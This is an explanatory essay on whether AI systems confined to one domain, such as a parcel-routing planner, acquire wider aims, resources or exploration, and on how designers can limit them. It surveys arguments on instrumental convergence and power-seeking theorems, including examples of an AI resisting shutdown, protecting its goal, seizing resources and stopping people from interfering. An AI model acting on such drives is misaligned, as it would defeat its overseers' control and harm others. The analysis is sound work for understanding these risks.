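# Domain-restricted AI systems: whether narrow goals lead to wider aims and exploration, and how designers can limit them

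## What it means to confine an AI system to one domain

Many AI systems have a job in only one field. A delivery company wants software that routes its vans, and a hospital wants software that answers medical questions but doesn't give tax advice. Domain restriction means any measure meant to keep a system's work within its field. The issue rarely arose with older software, because a route planner could only plan routes, but it does arise with systems that can read, plan, write code and operate a computer. Would a capable system whose only job is delivering parcels have reasons to study other subjects, or to acquire money, computing power or influence? Could training leave it with a broader aim than its designers intended? How much can designers take away before the system gets worse at its job?

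For example, an imaginary parcel planner has only the goal that parcels arrive on time. The example does not yet specify how much the planner knows, what other abilities it has, or whether it can do more than print a list of routes.

### Goals, agents and domains

An agent is a system that chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. It need not be a person, and it can have a goal without having feelings. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced AI, warns against reading human passions into machines. By intelligence he means only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The planner has a goal in the sense that it chooses the actions it expects to produce a certain outcome. If a bridge closes and another road now gets the parcels there sooner, it chooses that road.

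An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals are deliberately odd, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi forever. His example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone has an urge to file one, but people with very different aims do it because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of those aims. For the parcel planner, punctual arrival is the final goal and full fuel tanks are an instrumental one, since the planner would have no use for fuel if the company switched to bicycles.

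A domain is a field of work, consisting of a family of tasks and the facts and actions that belong to them. Its boundaries are imprecise. Street maps clearly belong to parcel delivery, and weather forecasts probably do. A port strike, a driver's bad back and a council vote on closing the town centre to vans can all make parcels late, yet few people would count medicine or local politics as part of the delivery business. A fact can therefore matter to a domain without belonging to it, and much of the disagreement about narrow systems comes from this distinction.

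### Four limits

Designers can restrict a system's goals, competence, knowledge or authority. These are separate decisions, and each would affect the planner differently.

| Limit | What it restricts | The parcel planner under this limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal limit | What the system tries to bring about | It aims at punctual parcels and nothing else |
| Competence limit | Which tasks the system can do well | It plans routes expertly but cannot write a persuasive letter or a working program |
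| Knowledge limit | Which facts and subjects the system has learned or can observe | It has maps, addresses and traffic reports, but nothing on the company's finances or the computers it runs on |
| Authority limit | Which requests the system answers and which tools and actions it may use | It hands routes to a human dispatcher and cannot message drivers, hire vans or spend money |

The planner as first described has only a goal limit. Its goal, "parcels arrive on time," is narrow in subject but sets no limit on the number of parcels, the number of years, or the effort used.

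Competence and knowledge are the easiest to confuse. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) is a proposal for getting specialist problem-solvers out of very powerful AI. Drexler distinguishes the two with the example of an infant, who can learn any language but does not yet know any words. He wanted to build systems with great learning ability and almost no knowledge, and then control what information each one received, which he called "knowledge metering". This works best for facts that depend on historical accident, such as the vocabulary of Chinese, which nobody can work out from sources that do not contain any. It works less well for facts that a clever system can infer, and Drexler conceded that, with informal knowledge of the world, it may be extremely hard to judge how much a system could infer. For example, the planner's list of addresses and delivery times was not meant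 to teach it about the town, but a good reasoner could probably tell from the list which buildings are hospitals and which households are out all day.

Drexler separately considered the channel between a specialist system and its users. The system could accept tasks and give answers only in a fixed technical form, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. This restricts how it can affect the world, however much it has learned.

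Existing systems combine the limits in very different ways. The chess engine Stockfish has all four. It stores the board as 64-bit numbers in which each bit stands for one square, and it gives the pieces numerical codes. *Bitboard-Based Game Representation in Stockfish* (sankethbk, 2026) describes this scheme, which can represent only chess. A neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions then gives each position a value, which a search uses to find the best move, according to the project's own announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. With this design, Stockfish reaches an estimated 3653 on chess's Elo rating scale. The encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)* ranks it as the strongest engine running on ordinary processors as of June 2026.

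Drexler recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that a machine attempting perfect chess might have a very large subgoal: converting the resources of the universe into computers. The chess engine Stockfish has roughly the same goal as Minsky's machine, but it does not try to acquire computers, because no chess move acquires one and no pattern of bits on its board represents one. Limits on its competence, knowledge and authority confine it, so its record gives little evidence about what a goal limit achieves alone.

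A clinic might put a general-purpose model, one trained on broad data that can do tasks in many fields, on its website with an instruction to answer only medical questions. The instruction is an authority limit. It may also shift what the model is trying to do in that conversation, but it doesn't remove any of the model's skills or knowledge. The model declines questions about inheritance tax, but a visitor who gets around the instruction can still get tax advice from it.

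An agent with one small task can be broad in almost every other respect. Suppose its task is to repair a single fault in a program, and it has a web browser and a command line, a text window through which it can run other programs on the machine. With these tools, it could also download software, write to strangers or change files unrelated to the fault. Judging how confined this agent is by its task alone would give the wrong answer, as would judging the clinic's model by the questions it agrees to answer.

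### New goals, wide means and wider jobs

If the parcel planner began to collect reports on labour disputes at a foreign port, observers might say it had "gone beyond its domain". That phrase could mean three different things.

The planner may have gained a new final goal, in which case it would follow labour disputes for their own sake, even when no parcel depended on them. Bostrom gives a general argument against expecting an agent to reason its way into such a change. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them, although it constantly revises its instrumental goals as it learns. He allows exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal to win the trust of others, or drop part of an old one that takes up too much storage. The argument also covers only changes that the agent would choose or could resist.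 It does not show that training produced the intended goal in the first place, which is what most of the serious doubts are about.

Another explanation is that the goal has stayed the same and only the means have widened. A dock strike delays containers and makes parcels late, and a planner that learns of the strike early can reroute the goods. This fits Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, that the same instrumental goals, such as resources, knowledge and continued operation, serve many different final goals. He applies it even to a superintelligent system that cares only about the decimals of pi. In many situations, that system would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources because more hardware would let it calculate more decimals, even if it never valued hardware for its own sake.

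Or people may have widened the job. A manager who likes the routes asks the planner to set the drivers' shifts too, then to deal with the fuel supplier, then to draft the company's reply to the council about the town centre. This can happen even if the planner has no wider goals of its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists moral hazard as the obvious disadvantage of an AI that carries out whatever limited tasks its users set, because having such an AI is a constant temptation. The entry concerns users with a great deal of power, which is a graver matter than a busy depot manager, but in both cases the people giving the orders widen the job. Drexler noted a similar problem in engineering, where someone links several safe specialist systems together and the combination is risky.

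These explanations predict different behaviour. If the planner's only final goal was punctual parcels, its interest in the port should fade once the company stopped importing anything. If it had acquired a new final goal, that interest would continue. If staff had widened its job, there would be a record of their instructions. The explanations also call for different remedies. Better training might correct a goal that came out wrong, but it would not stop a manager from adding duties. Nor would it address the argument about wide means, which already assumes a perfectly trained narrow goal.

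### Where the question comes from

In the best-known early version of the worry, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. Yudkowsky (2001) calls this the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of how to build a benevolent AI. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, names Minsky as a possible source of the idea.

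Yudkowsky was less worried about this scenario than its name suggests. If an AI works on the problem because a person asked, and because it cares more broadly about what people want, then destroying that person defeats the purpose, and he expected an AI intelligent enough to rebuild the solar system to notice this. He was alarmed by the idea of making the proof the machine's only final goal. The person who asks for a proof wants it as a means to other things. If designers leave that context out, nothing in the machine's goal requires that there be someone to receive the answer, or that six billion lives matter more than the answer. This complicates the hope of making AI safe by giving it small goals, because narrowing a system's goals can remove its reasons for restraint along with its reasons for ambition. The difficulty is most acute when the goal limit is the only safeguard, as in the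 thought experiment.

The Riemann hypothesis has since been proved without a specialist machine. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found working with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checkers had passed it. The proof shows that a hard, narrow problem can be solved with a broad system and without anything like a solar system's worth of hardware. It does not refute the thought experiment, which concerned a machine with no other final goal and a free hand to gather resources.

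After writing about the danger of a single goal, Yudkowsky considered the possibility of building an AI limited in scope and power. The Arbital entry describes such a system as one that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. It contrasts this with a "Sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. Because the tasks are small, the system needs only enough power to complete them. Several variants in the entry are restricted in other ways. An "Oracle" only answers questions, which is an authority limit. A "behaviorist genie" may understand the material world very well but models human minds little or not at all, which is mainly a knowledge limit.

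In the discussion below the entry, a critic of the proposal argued that a system of this type needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. If that is right, its owners will be under constant pressure to let it decide more by itself. Yudkowsky notes several obstacles in *Limited AGI*, a short entry last updated in 2017. One is that a general system can often derive a particular ability from its general ones, so designers cannot simply leave that ability out.

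That obstacle matters more now than when he wrote it down, because most of the strong systems that people would like to confine are general. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) even claim that the most competent systems in any particular domain are general ones. Chess is a counterexample, and they themselves note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text. For language and coding, though, the claim mostly holds, partly, it seems, because some narrow skills rest on simpler ones that a system learns only from broad data. The best models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, and developers who want a specialist usually take a general model and train it further on the one task. A company that wanted the parcel planner today might well start the same way, with a model already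 trained on material about labour law, persuasion and computer security.

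## The argument that a narrow goal calls for wide-ranging means

A broadly trained model that is given one small job may still act well beyond it. The standard argument for this comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless, because a sufficiently advanced system will tend to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources whatever its goal. He called these tendencies "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

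Omohundro's favourite example was a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation from March 2008, he argued that such a robot could be dangerous and compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't play chess when switched off, so if it judges its options by how much they help it play chess, it will act to stay on. A better algorithm would improve all its future games, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself. It will also protect its goal, because with a different goal it might not play chess at all. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter, so the robot has a reason to acquire them even if they belong to others.

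Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence generalises this argument. Certain things would help with many final goals in many situations, so he infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list also includes better technology. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower might resist, whereas the argument relies only on means-ends reasoning. He gives the example of a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small volume of space, such as its home planet. It would still have reason to gather matter from elsewhere to build defences around that volume and computers to plan the best use of what is inside it.

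### Four premises

Bostrom wrote mainly about superintelligent agents with few rivals. For a restricted system, the argument works only if four things are true:

1. The system chooses its actions by their predicted effect on its goal.
2. Things outside its domain could raise the chance of success.
3. The system can represent those things and reach them.
4. Nothing else it values, and no cost, outweighs the gain.

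If all of them hold, the system will use means from outside its domain even though its goal stays as narrow as the designers made it.

The parcel planner satisfies premise 1 because the example defines it that way. Stockfish satisfies it too, at least within a game, since it searches for the move that leads to the best position. Whether capable AI systems in general choose this way is less certain. Omohundro expected them to, because inconsistent preferences harm the agent that holds them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and others can exploit this. He expected a self-improving system to remove such weaknesses until it behaved as an expected utility maximiser, scoring every outcome, weighting each score by the outcome's probability and taking the action with the highest total. Bostrom was less worried about inconsistency,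 at least in an agent's beliefs, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping them.

Premise 2 is easy to satisfy even when the goal is narrow. More processors, early warning of a port strike and a friendly town council would all help parcels arrive on time. More computing time would also help Stockfish by letting it search further ahead.

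Stockfish does not satisfy premise 3, because its code for the board can represent only chess and its only action is to pick a move. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, bases its whole reply to Omohundro on this point. Programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space, the set of positions and moves that it works through. The goal has no meaning outside that space, so extra computing power could never lead the program to pursue it there. Omohundro had said that an intelligent system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, for instance by building other agents to do what it could not do itself, but a system cannot work around a barrier that it cannot represent.

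The disagreement is smaller than the post's tone suggests. The post's author accepts that a chess player whose search space included actions in the wider world, such as a military drone taught to play chess, could find the tactics Omohundro described. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes "actions in the world". So both expect trouble from a chess player that can understand and affect its surroundings. Stockfish plays chess at a superhuman level without this ability, which counts against any reading of Omohundro in which playing strength alone is enough to cause trouble.

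Whether the parcel planner satisfies premise 3 depends on how the company builds it. A version that turns addresses into routes and hands them to a dispatcher is close to Stockfish. If it also reads the news, it can represent the port strike, but it can respond only by changing routes. A version built from a general-purpose model and given an e-mail account and a company credit card satisfies the premise from the start. Limits on competence, knowledge and authority all work against this premise, but a limit on the goal does not.

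Premise 4 concerns costs and competing values. Suppose that renting more computers would raise the share of punctual parcels from 98 to 98.1 per cent. If the planner's only goal is punctual parcels, it should rent them at any price, because saving money isn't part of that goal. It would decline only if the expense interfered with deliveries, for example by using up the fuel budget. Bostrom makes the same point with an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them repeatedly to be more certain that there were 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep checking, and gathering resources for further checks, if checking uses up nothing it values and no other action would serve its goal better.

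He also wrote that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology for acquiring them, or for one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything. A parcel planner in an ordinary town is in roughly that position, because other people own the computers, the roads and the port, and they charge for them or defend them. This gives some protection, but it depends on the planner's circumstances and would weaken as the planner became more capable.

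### What would help and what an agent will do

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues against inferring that agents will pursue something because it would be useful to them. He points out that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims joined by the word "implying". "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

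He adds a claim about degree, which is that many agents would pursue these things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity ("Catastrophic Goal Pursuit"). Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Some writers defend the claim at full strength. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an artificial superintelligence that wants to "claim all of the stars as resources". The same general thesis also covers a planner that goes outside its domain by telephoning the port every morning, but evidence that a planner would do this is not evidence that an AI would try to claim the stars.

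Thorstad's objection is to premise 4, and it applies better to a person than to a narrow machine. He leaves the bank alone because of his other values, and the parcel planner has none. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, made this point. It said that artificial agents would not automatically acquire a lust for power, but would not automatically acquire "a human sense of fairness, compassion, or conservatism" either. Thorstad answers that language models have learned a good deal about morality from human writing and can recognise when a crude instruction should give way to other concerns. That may well help, but a planner that leaves the bank alone for this reason no longer has just one narrow goal, and designers who rely on its restraint are relying on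 values that a strict goal limit would have left out.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace such examples with a proof. They used Markov decision processes, which are simple model worlds made up of states. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to a state, possibly by chance, and collects that state's reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues asked which actions are optimal for most of the possible ways of assigning rewards to states, rather than for a single goal.

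A small example shows how the result works. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, S, where the agent stays forever. The right path leads to a junction, where the agent can choose any one of three end states, A, B or C, and stay there forever. Only the long-run average reward matters, so rewards collected on the way make no difference. The best policy is to go to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward.

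Now draw the four rewards independently from one continuous distribution, so that a tie has probability zero. Nothing distinguishes the four draws, so each state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. The right path is best if the winner is A, B or C:

P(right is best) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4.

The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, or even really on chance. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The 4 lands on S in 6 of them and on one of the other states in 18, which is again three-quarters. Turner and colleagues call the full set of such reassignments the "orbit" of a reward function. Their general proof shows that if the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, perhaps with the states relabelled, then each reward function that favours left can be paired with a swapped version that favours right. At least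 half of every orbit therefore favours right or is indifferent. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) improved "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" for a toy world of this kind. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, which has far more states, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die at once.

"Power" has an exact meaning here. It is the agent's average ability to collect reward from a given state s, across a range of possible reward functions:

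POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, S has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. As γ approaches 1, the power of the junction approaches 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

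The most useful application is to shutdown. Modellers often represent a switched-off agent as a single state with no way out, like S, and most reward functions then favour avoiding that state. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that weigh the distant future heavily will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

They note that the theorem covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and most real tasks hide some of the facts. The proof also requires the two sets of options to be symmetric, and irregular chance events can break that symmetry. They even describe a world in which one move leads to more power, in their sense, than another but is optimal half as often. A later version of the paper adds that they assume the reward function is a reasonable description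 of the trained agent's goals, which they consider roughly true of chess with a reward for winning, but not true in general.

Another difficulty is that a domain-restricted system's reward may not distinguish between some of the end states. Suppose the parcel planner hands over its routes and stops on the left path, while on the right path it keeps running and ends up with one, two or three rented servers. Its reward depends only on whether parcels arrive on time. If neither the servers nor the extra running time affects punctuality, all four end states earn the same reward and neither path is better. If the extra running time affects punctuality but the number of servers doesn't, the right path's three end states, A, B and C, must share one reward. That leaves two independent draws instead of four, and the probability that the right path is best falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

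A reward that concerns only states of the domain therefore breaks the symmetry. The proof swaps rewards between states, and here a swap would turn a goal about parcels into a goal about how many servers the planner holds, which is the kind of goal the designers have excluded. But they have not excluded servers as a means, so if two servers produce more punctual routes than one, a reward about parcels alone favours renting two. Whether they do is a question about routing, which is premise 2 again, and answering it requires looking at how routing works.

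Thorstad finds a related weakness in the counting itself. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If ten end states of this kind replace S in the small case above, the left path has ten of the thirteen draws, and most reward functions favour it. Either designers can make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the ten states hardly differ and ignore their number. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, but it also undermines the original count, which depended on treating shutdown as one state and survival as many.

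Thorstad also doubts that reassigning rewards tells us much about any actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to those two outcomes would reverse that preference, but he doesn't hold it merely by luck, because his upbringing made it far more likely than the reverse. Training may do the same for an AI's preferences. Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. Thorstad's objection is stronger the more reliably training produces the goal designers intended, since a count of all possible goals then matters less.

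### Predicting an agent from its power alone

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, drops most of Turner and colleagues' assumptions about the environment. It responds to recent sceptics, including Thorstad, who made an earlier version of his case in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney's agents face decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events that end in outcomes. He assumes that the agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must do so. A "random agent" is one whose utility function an observer knows almost nothing about. Every reshuffling of its utilities among outcomes is equally likely, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

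An agent has more power, on this account, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney tests several ways of making "wider" precise:

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | is more likely to choose X than Y |
| X extends the lotteries of Y in every direction | chooses X with probability 1 |
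| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides, once the outcomes have been relabelled | is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| X extends the lotteries of Y in every direction, once the outcomes have been relabelled | is more likely to choose X than Y |

The thesis is therefore partly true. Survival usually meets the condition in the table's first row, because an agent that survives can still do nothing. Money, energy and computing power help with almost anything, so with some idealisation they meet the stronger condition in the second row.

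Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what random agents will prefer. A version of his proof uses four outcomes. In position X, the agent can eliminate one outcome and then has an equal chance of each of the other three. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/6. An easily pleased agent, for which one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1, has an expected value of 1 in X and 5/6 in Y. A demanding agent, for which one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, has an expected value of 1/3 in X and 1/2 in Y. Which position gives more power depends on the agent's goals, so an observer who knows nothing about those goals cannot predict which position the agent will prefer.

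Tarsney's exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That position ranks very highly under almost every utility function, and the agent may accept large losses or risks to reach it. He thinks the thesis may predict relatively little in a world of many competing parties, where even the strongest cannot hope for such control and trying to get it is dangerous. A planner working for one delivery company is in that kind of world. More power for one party also doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any toppings by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza. They come into conflict when they want different toppings and refuse to give way.

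Dmitri Gallow, one of the philosophers Tarsney was replying to, examined what follows if an agent's desires are random. As Thorstad and Tarsney report his results, some instrumental goals are convergent, and a superintelligent agent may tend to favour choices that keep its options open. Gallow doesn't find the same support for seeking power. Disempowering humans might even reduce the agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. He also warns against making the thesis true by definition, since power is trivially useful if it just means the ability to achieve one's ends with no downside. He concludes that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a troubling sense without assuming more about what they want.

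People know more about a domain-restricted system because they chose its goal. They can check which outside things would serve that goal and which of those the system can reach. Results about random desires don't show whether the parcel planner's goal calls for wide-ranging means. They are most relevant where designers are unsure what goal their system ended up with.

### Whether hard tasks produce determined agents

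All of this assumes that the system pursues a goal. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defends that assumption for very capable AI. Long projects in a complicated world keep running into surprises, so a system that finishes them needs general skill at foreseeing obstacles and finding ways around them, and the persistence to keep using that skill. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior", by which it means persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result. Companies want AI that can complete long projects, so they will select for this behaviour whether or not they are thinking about goals.

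*Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report on MIRI's website, applies similar reasoning to original scientific research, which it treats as a hard task that takes a lot of work towards an outcome. Its forecast is about future systems, and it accepts that those of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable or goal-directed.

This argument mainly defends premise 1, but MIRI also draws conclusions about premise 4. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. An AI persistent enough to get the ball around the wall also has reason to stop people from interfering, especially by switching it off or changing its goal. Thorstad would answer that an agent may care about the person as well as the ball. MIRI doubts that developers can reliably give an AI such concerns.

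MIRI illustrates its argument with the chess engine Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent, changes its plans as soon as something blocks them, and prepares for threats many moves ahead. Stockfish has all the persistence MIRI describes but directs it only at the board, so persistence alone does not satisfy premise 3. The argument applies to a restricted system only if its job also demands broad skill, and jobs vary a good deal in how much they demand. Choosing tomorrow's routes for forty vans is a difficult calculation with few surprises, but keeping parcels on time for five years, through strikes, floods and a supplier's bankruptcy, would require a planner that can understand and influence many things besides roads.

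## When a narrow goal calls for exploration

Information is often the easiest useful resource for a system to get from outside its domain. The parcel planner can read the local news without buying anything or persuading anyone, and it may find a better road that way. Exploration means acting in order to learn, at some expense to immediate results. A planner whose only goal is punctual delivery can still have a reason to explore, and decision theory gives a way to work out how strong that reason is.

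### Why free information does not hurt on average

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to achieve its goal by learning something before choosing. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never has negative value for an ideal reasoner. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

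The proof needs only a few symbols. An agent has to choose an option, a, and its payoff u(a, h) depends on which of several hypotheses, h, is true. Before choosing, it can make an observation with several possible results, e. P(h, e) is the probability that h is true and the result is e. An agent that chooses without looking can expect at most

max_a Σ_e Σ_h P(h, e) u(a, h).

An agent that looks first can pick a different option for each result, so it can expect

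Σ_e max_a Σ_h P(h, e) u(a, h).

The formulas differ only in the position of the maximum. Let a* be the best choice without looking. After any result, the agent that looked can still choose a*, so the option it chooses is worth at least as much as a* given that result. Since this holds for every result, it also holds for the sum. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in *Don't Look Now*. If each American state adopts the tax scheme that gives its own residents the highest total income, the country's total income is at least as high as under the best single national scheme.

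Looking is strictly better if a result might make a* no longer the best choice. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, stresses that this holds only on average, since a true report can still mislead. He imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they plan to stay in. A true report that it isn't raining raises the average for going out to 10. They go out, find it windy, and get 6 instead of 8.

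### What a festival report is worth

Suppose the planner can send a van by either of two routes, and there is a 40 per cent chance of a street festival. The van will be on time by route A if there is no festival, and by route B if there is one. Without further information, the planner should choose route A, which gives the van a 60 per cent chance of being on time.

Now suppose the planner can read a report that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a festival. Over a hundred typical days, the report will indicate no festival on 56, and route A will be on time on 48 of those. It will indicate a festival on the other 44, and route B will be on time on 32 of those. By following the report, the planner succeeds on 80 days instead of 60, so the report is worth 0.20.

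A less accurate report may be useless. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, a festival takes place on exactly half the days when one is reported, and route B is no better than route A on those days. A report that is nearly always wrong is useful, because the planner can act as if the opposite were true.

| How often the report is right | Best use of it | Vans on time | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
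| 100% | Follow it | 100% | 0.40 |
| 80% | Follow it | 80% | 0.20 |
| 40% to 60% | Ignore it | 60% | 0 |
| 20% | Do the opposite | 80% | 0.20 |

In practice, gathering information takes time or other resources, and Pettigrew subtracts this loss from the information's value. Suppose the van carries 50 parcels, so that the 80 per cent report is worth ten more on-time parcels on an average day. The planner should wait for the report if waiting makes four parcels late whichever route the van takes, but should send the van at once if waiting makes twelve late. Waiting also uses minutes that the planner could have spent comparing other routes.

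A second, independent report of the same quality raises the success rate only from 80 to 83.2 per cent. A third raises it to 89.6 per cent, because it breaks the tie when the first two disagree. The success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent however many reports the planner reads, so all possible information about the festival is worth at most 0.40.

An outside fact is therefore worth learning only if it can change a choice inside the domain and the improvement outweighs the resources spent learning it. The date of the festival passes this test. The name of the band probably doesn't, unless a famous band would draw enough people to block a second road. The test limits how much exploration is worthwhile, but a fact about any subject, even pop music, could pass it.

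In real jobs, more facts are useful than this example suggests, for two reasons. First, a planner makes similar choices every day, so learning how the council issues festival permits might help very little on any one morning but a good deal over five years. Second, the planner doesn't know which decisions it will face. Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds under this uncertainty, provided the agent takes account of the decision once it knows what it is. A planner can therefore have reason to learn things that have no use today, especially if it has a web browser and reading one more page takes almost no effort.

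### Exceptions to Good's theorem

Good's proof assumes that gathering information does not affect anything that success depends on. Suppose the planner calls the council to ask about the festival, and the call prompts an official to close route A to vans as a precaution. Even if the council's answer is accurate, the planner may have done better not to ask. This exception matters more as a system gains ways to act on the world, because more of its inquiries will change the thing it is asking about.

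The proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates its probabilities by the standard Bayesian rule, and learns exactly one item from a list of possible results that don't overlap. Ahmed and Salow challenge the last assumption with the example of an unmarked clock. Its hand can point to any of 60 positions, and a viewer can only tell where it is to within one position. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she thinks "even" is twice as likely as "odd" and will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, which she loses. If the hand points to an even number, she bets on "odd" and loses again. If she hadn't looked, she would have turned down both bets.

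The example works only if the viewer cannot infer the exact position from what she has seen, and philosophers disagree about whether someone could be in that situation. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle this, but they argue that "look before you leap" is not a platitude if it depends on a disputed claim about perception.

Good's theorem can also fail when an agent cannot put exact numbers on its beliefs. Pettigrew illustrates this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they prefer the bet whose odds they know. If they learn that the ball is not yellow, both choices become a choice between red and black, so they can't keep both preferences. In at least one of the two cases they would pay to avoid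 finding out whether the ball is yellow.

In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele show that the theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for handling them. They prefer theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require the agent to avoid it. For the parcel planner, which can estimate most of its odds from past deliveries, this matters less than the resources needed to gather evidence.

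### Finding the incentives in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a method that needs only a sketch of causes and effects, so a designer doesn't have to make a long list of every fact that might change a route. The sketch is called a causal influence diagram. Some points in it stand for the agent's decision, others for its payoff, and the rest for facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent observes that fact before choosing.

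In the planner's diagram, the festival affects the traffic, and the traffic and the chosen route together determine whether parcels arrive on time. Arrows also run from the festival to the report and from the report to the planner's decision. The diagram can be used to answer several questions.

To see whether the planner could gain from observing the festival directly, the designer imagines adding an arrow from the festival to the decision. The designer then checks whether knowing about the festival would help predict punctuality once the planner's route and everything else it observes are known. It would help if the planner had only the 80 per cent report, but not if it received exact traffic conditions for both routes, because the festival affects parcels only through the traffic. A designer who doesn't want the planner to seek information about festivals could therefore give it exact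 traffic data.

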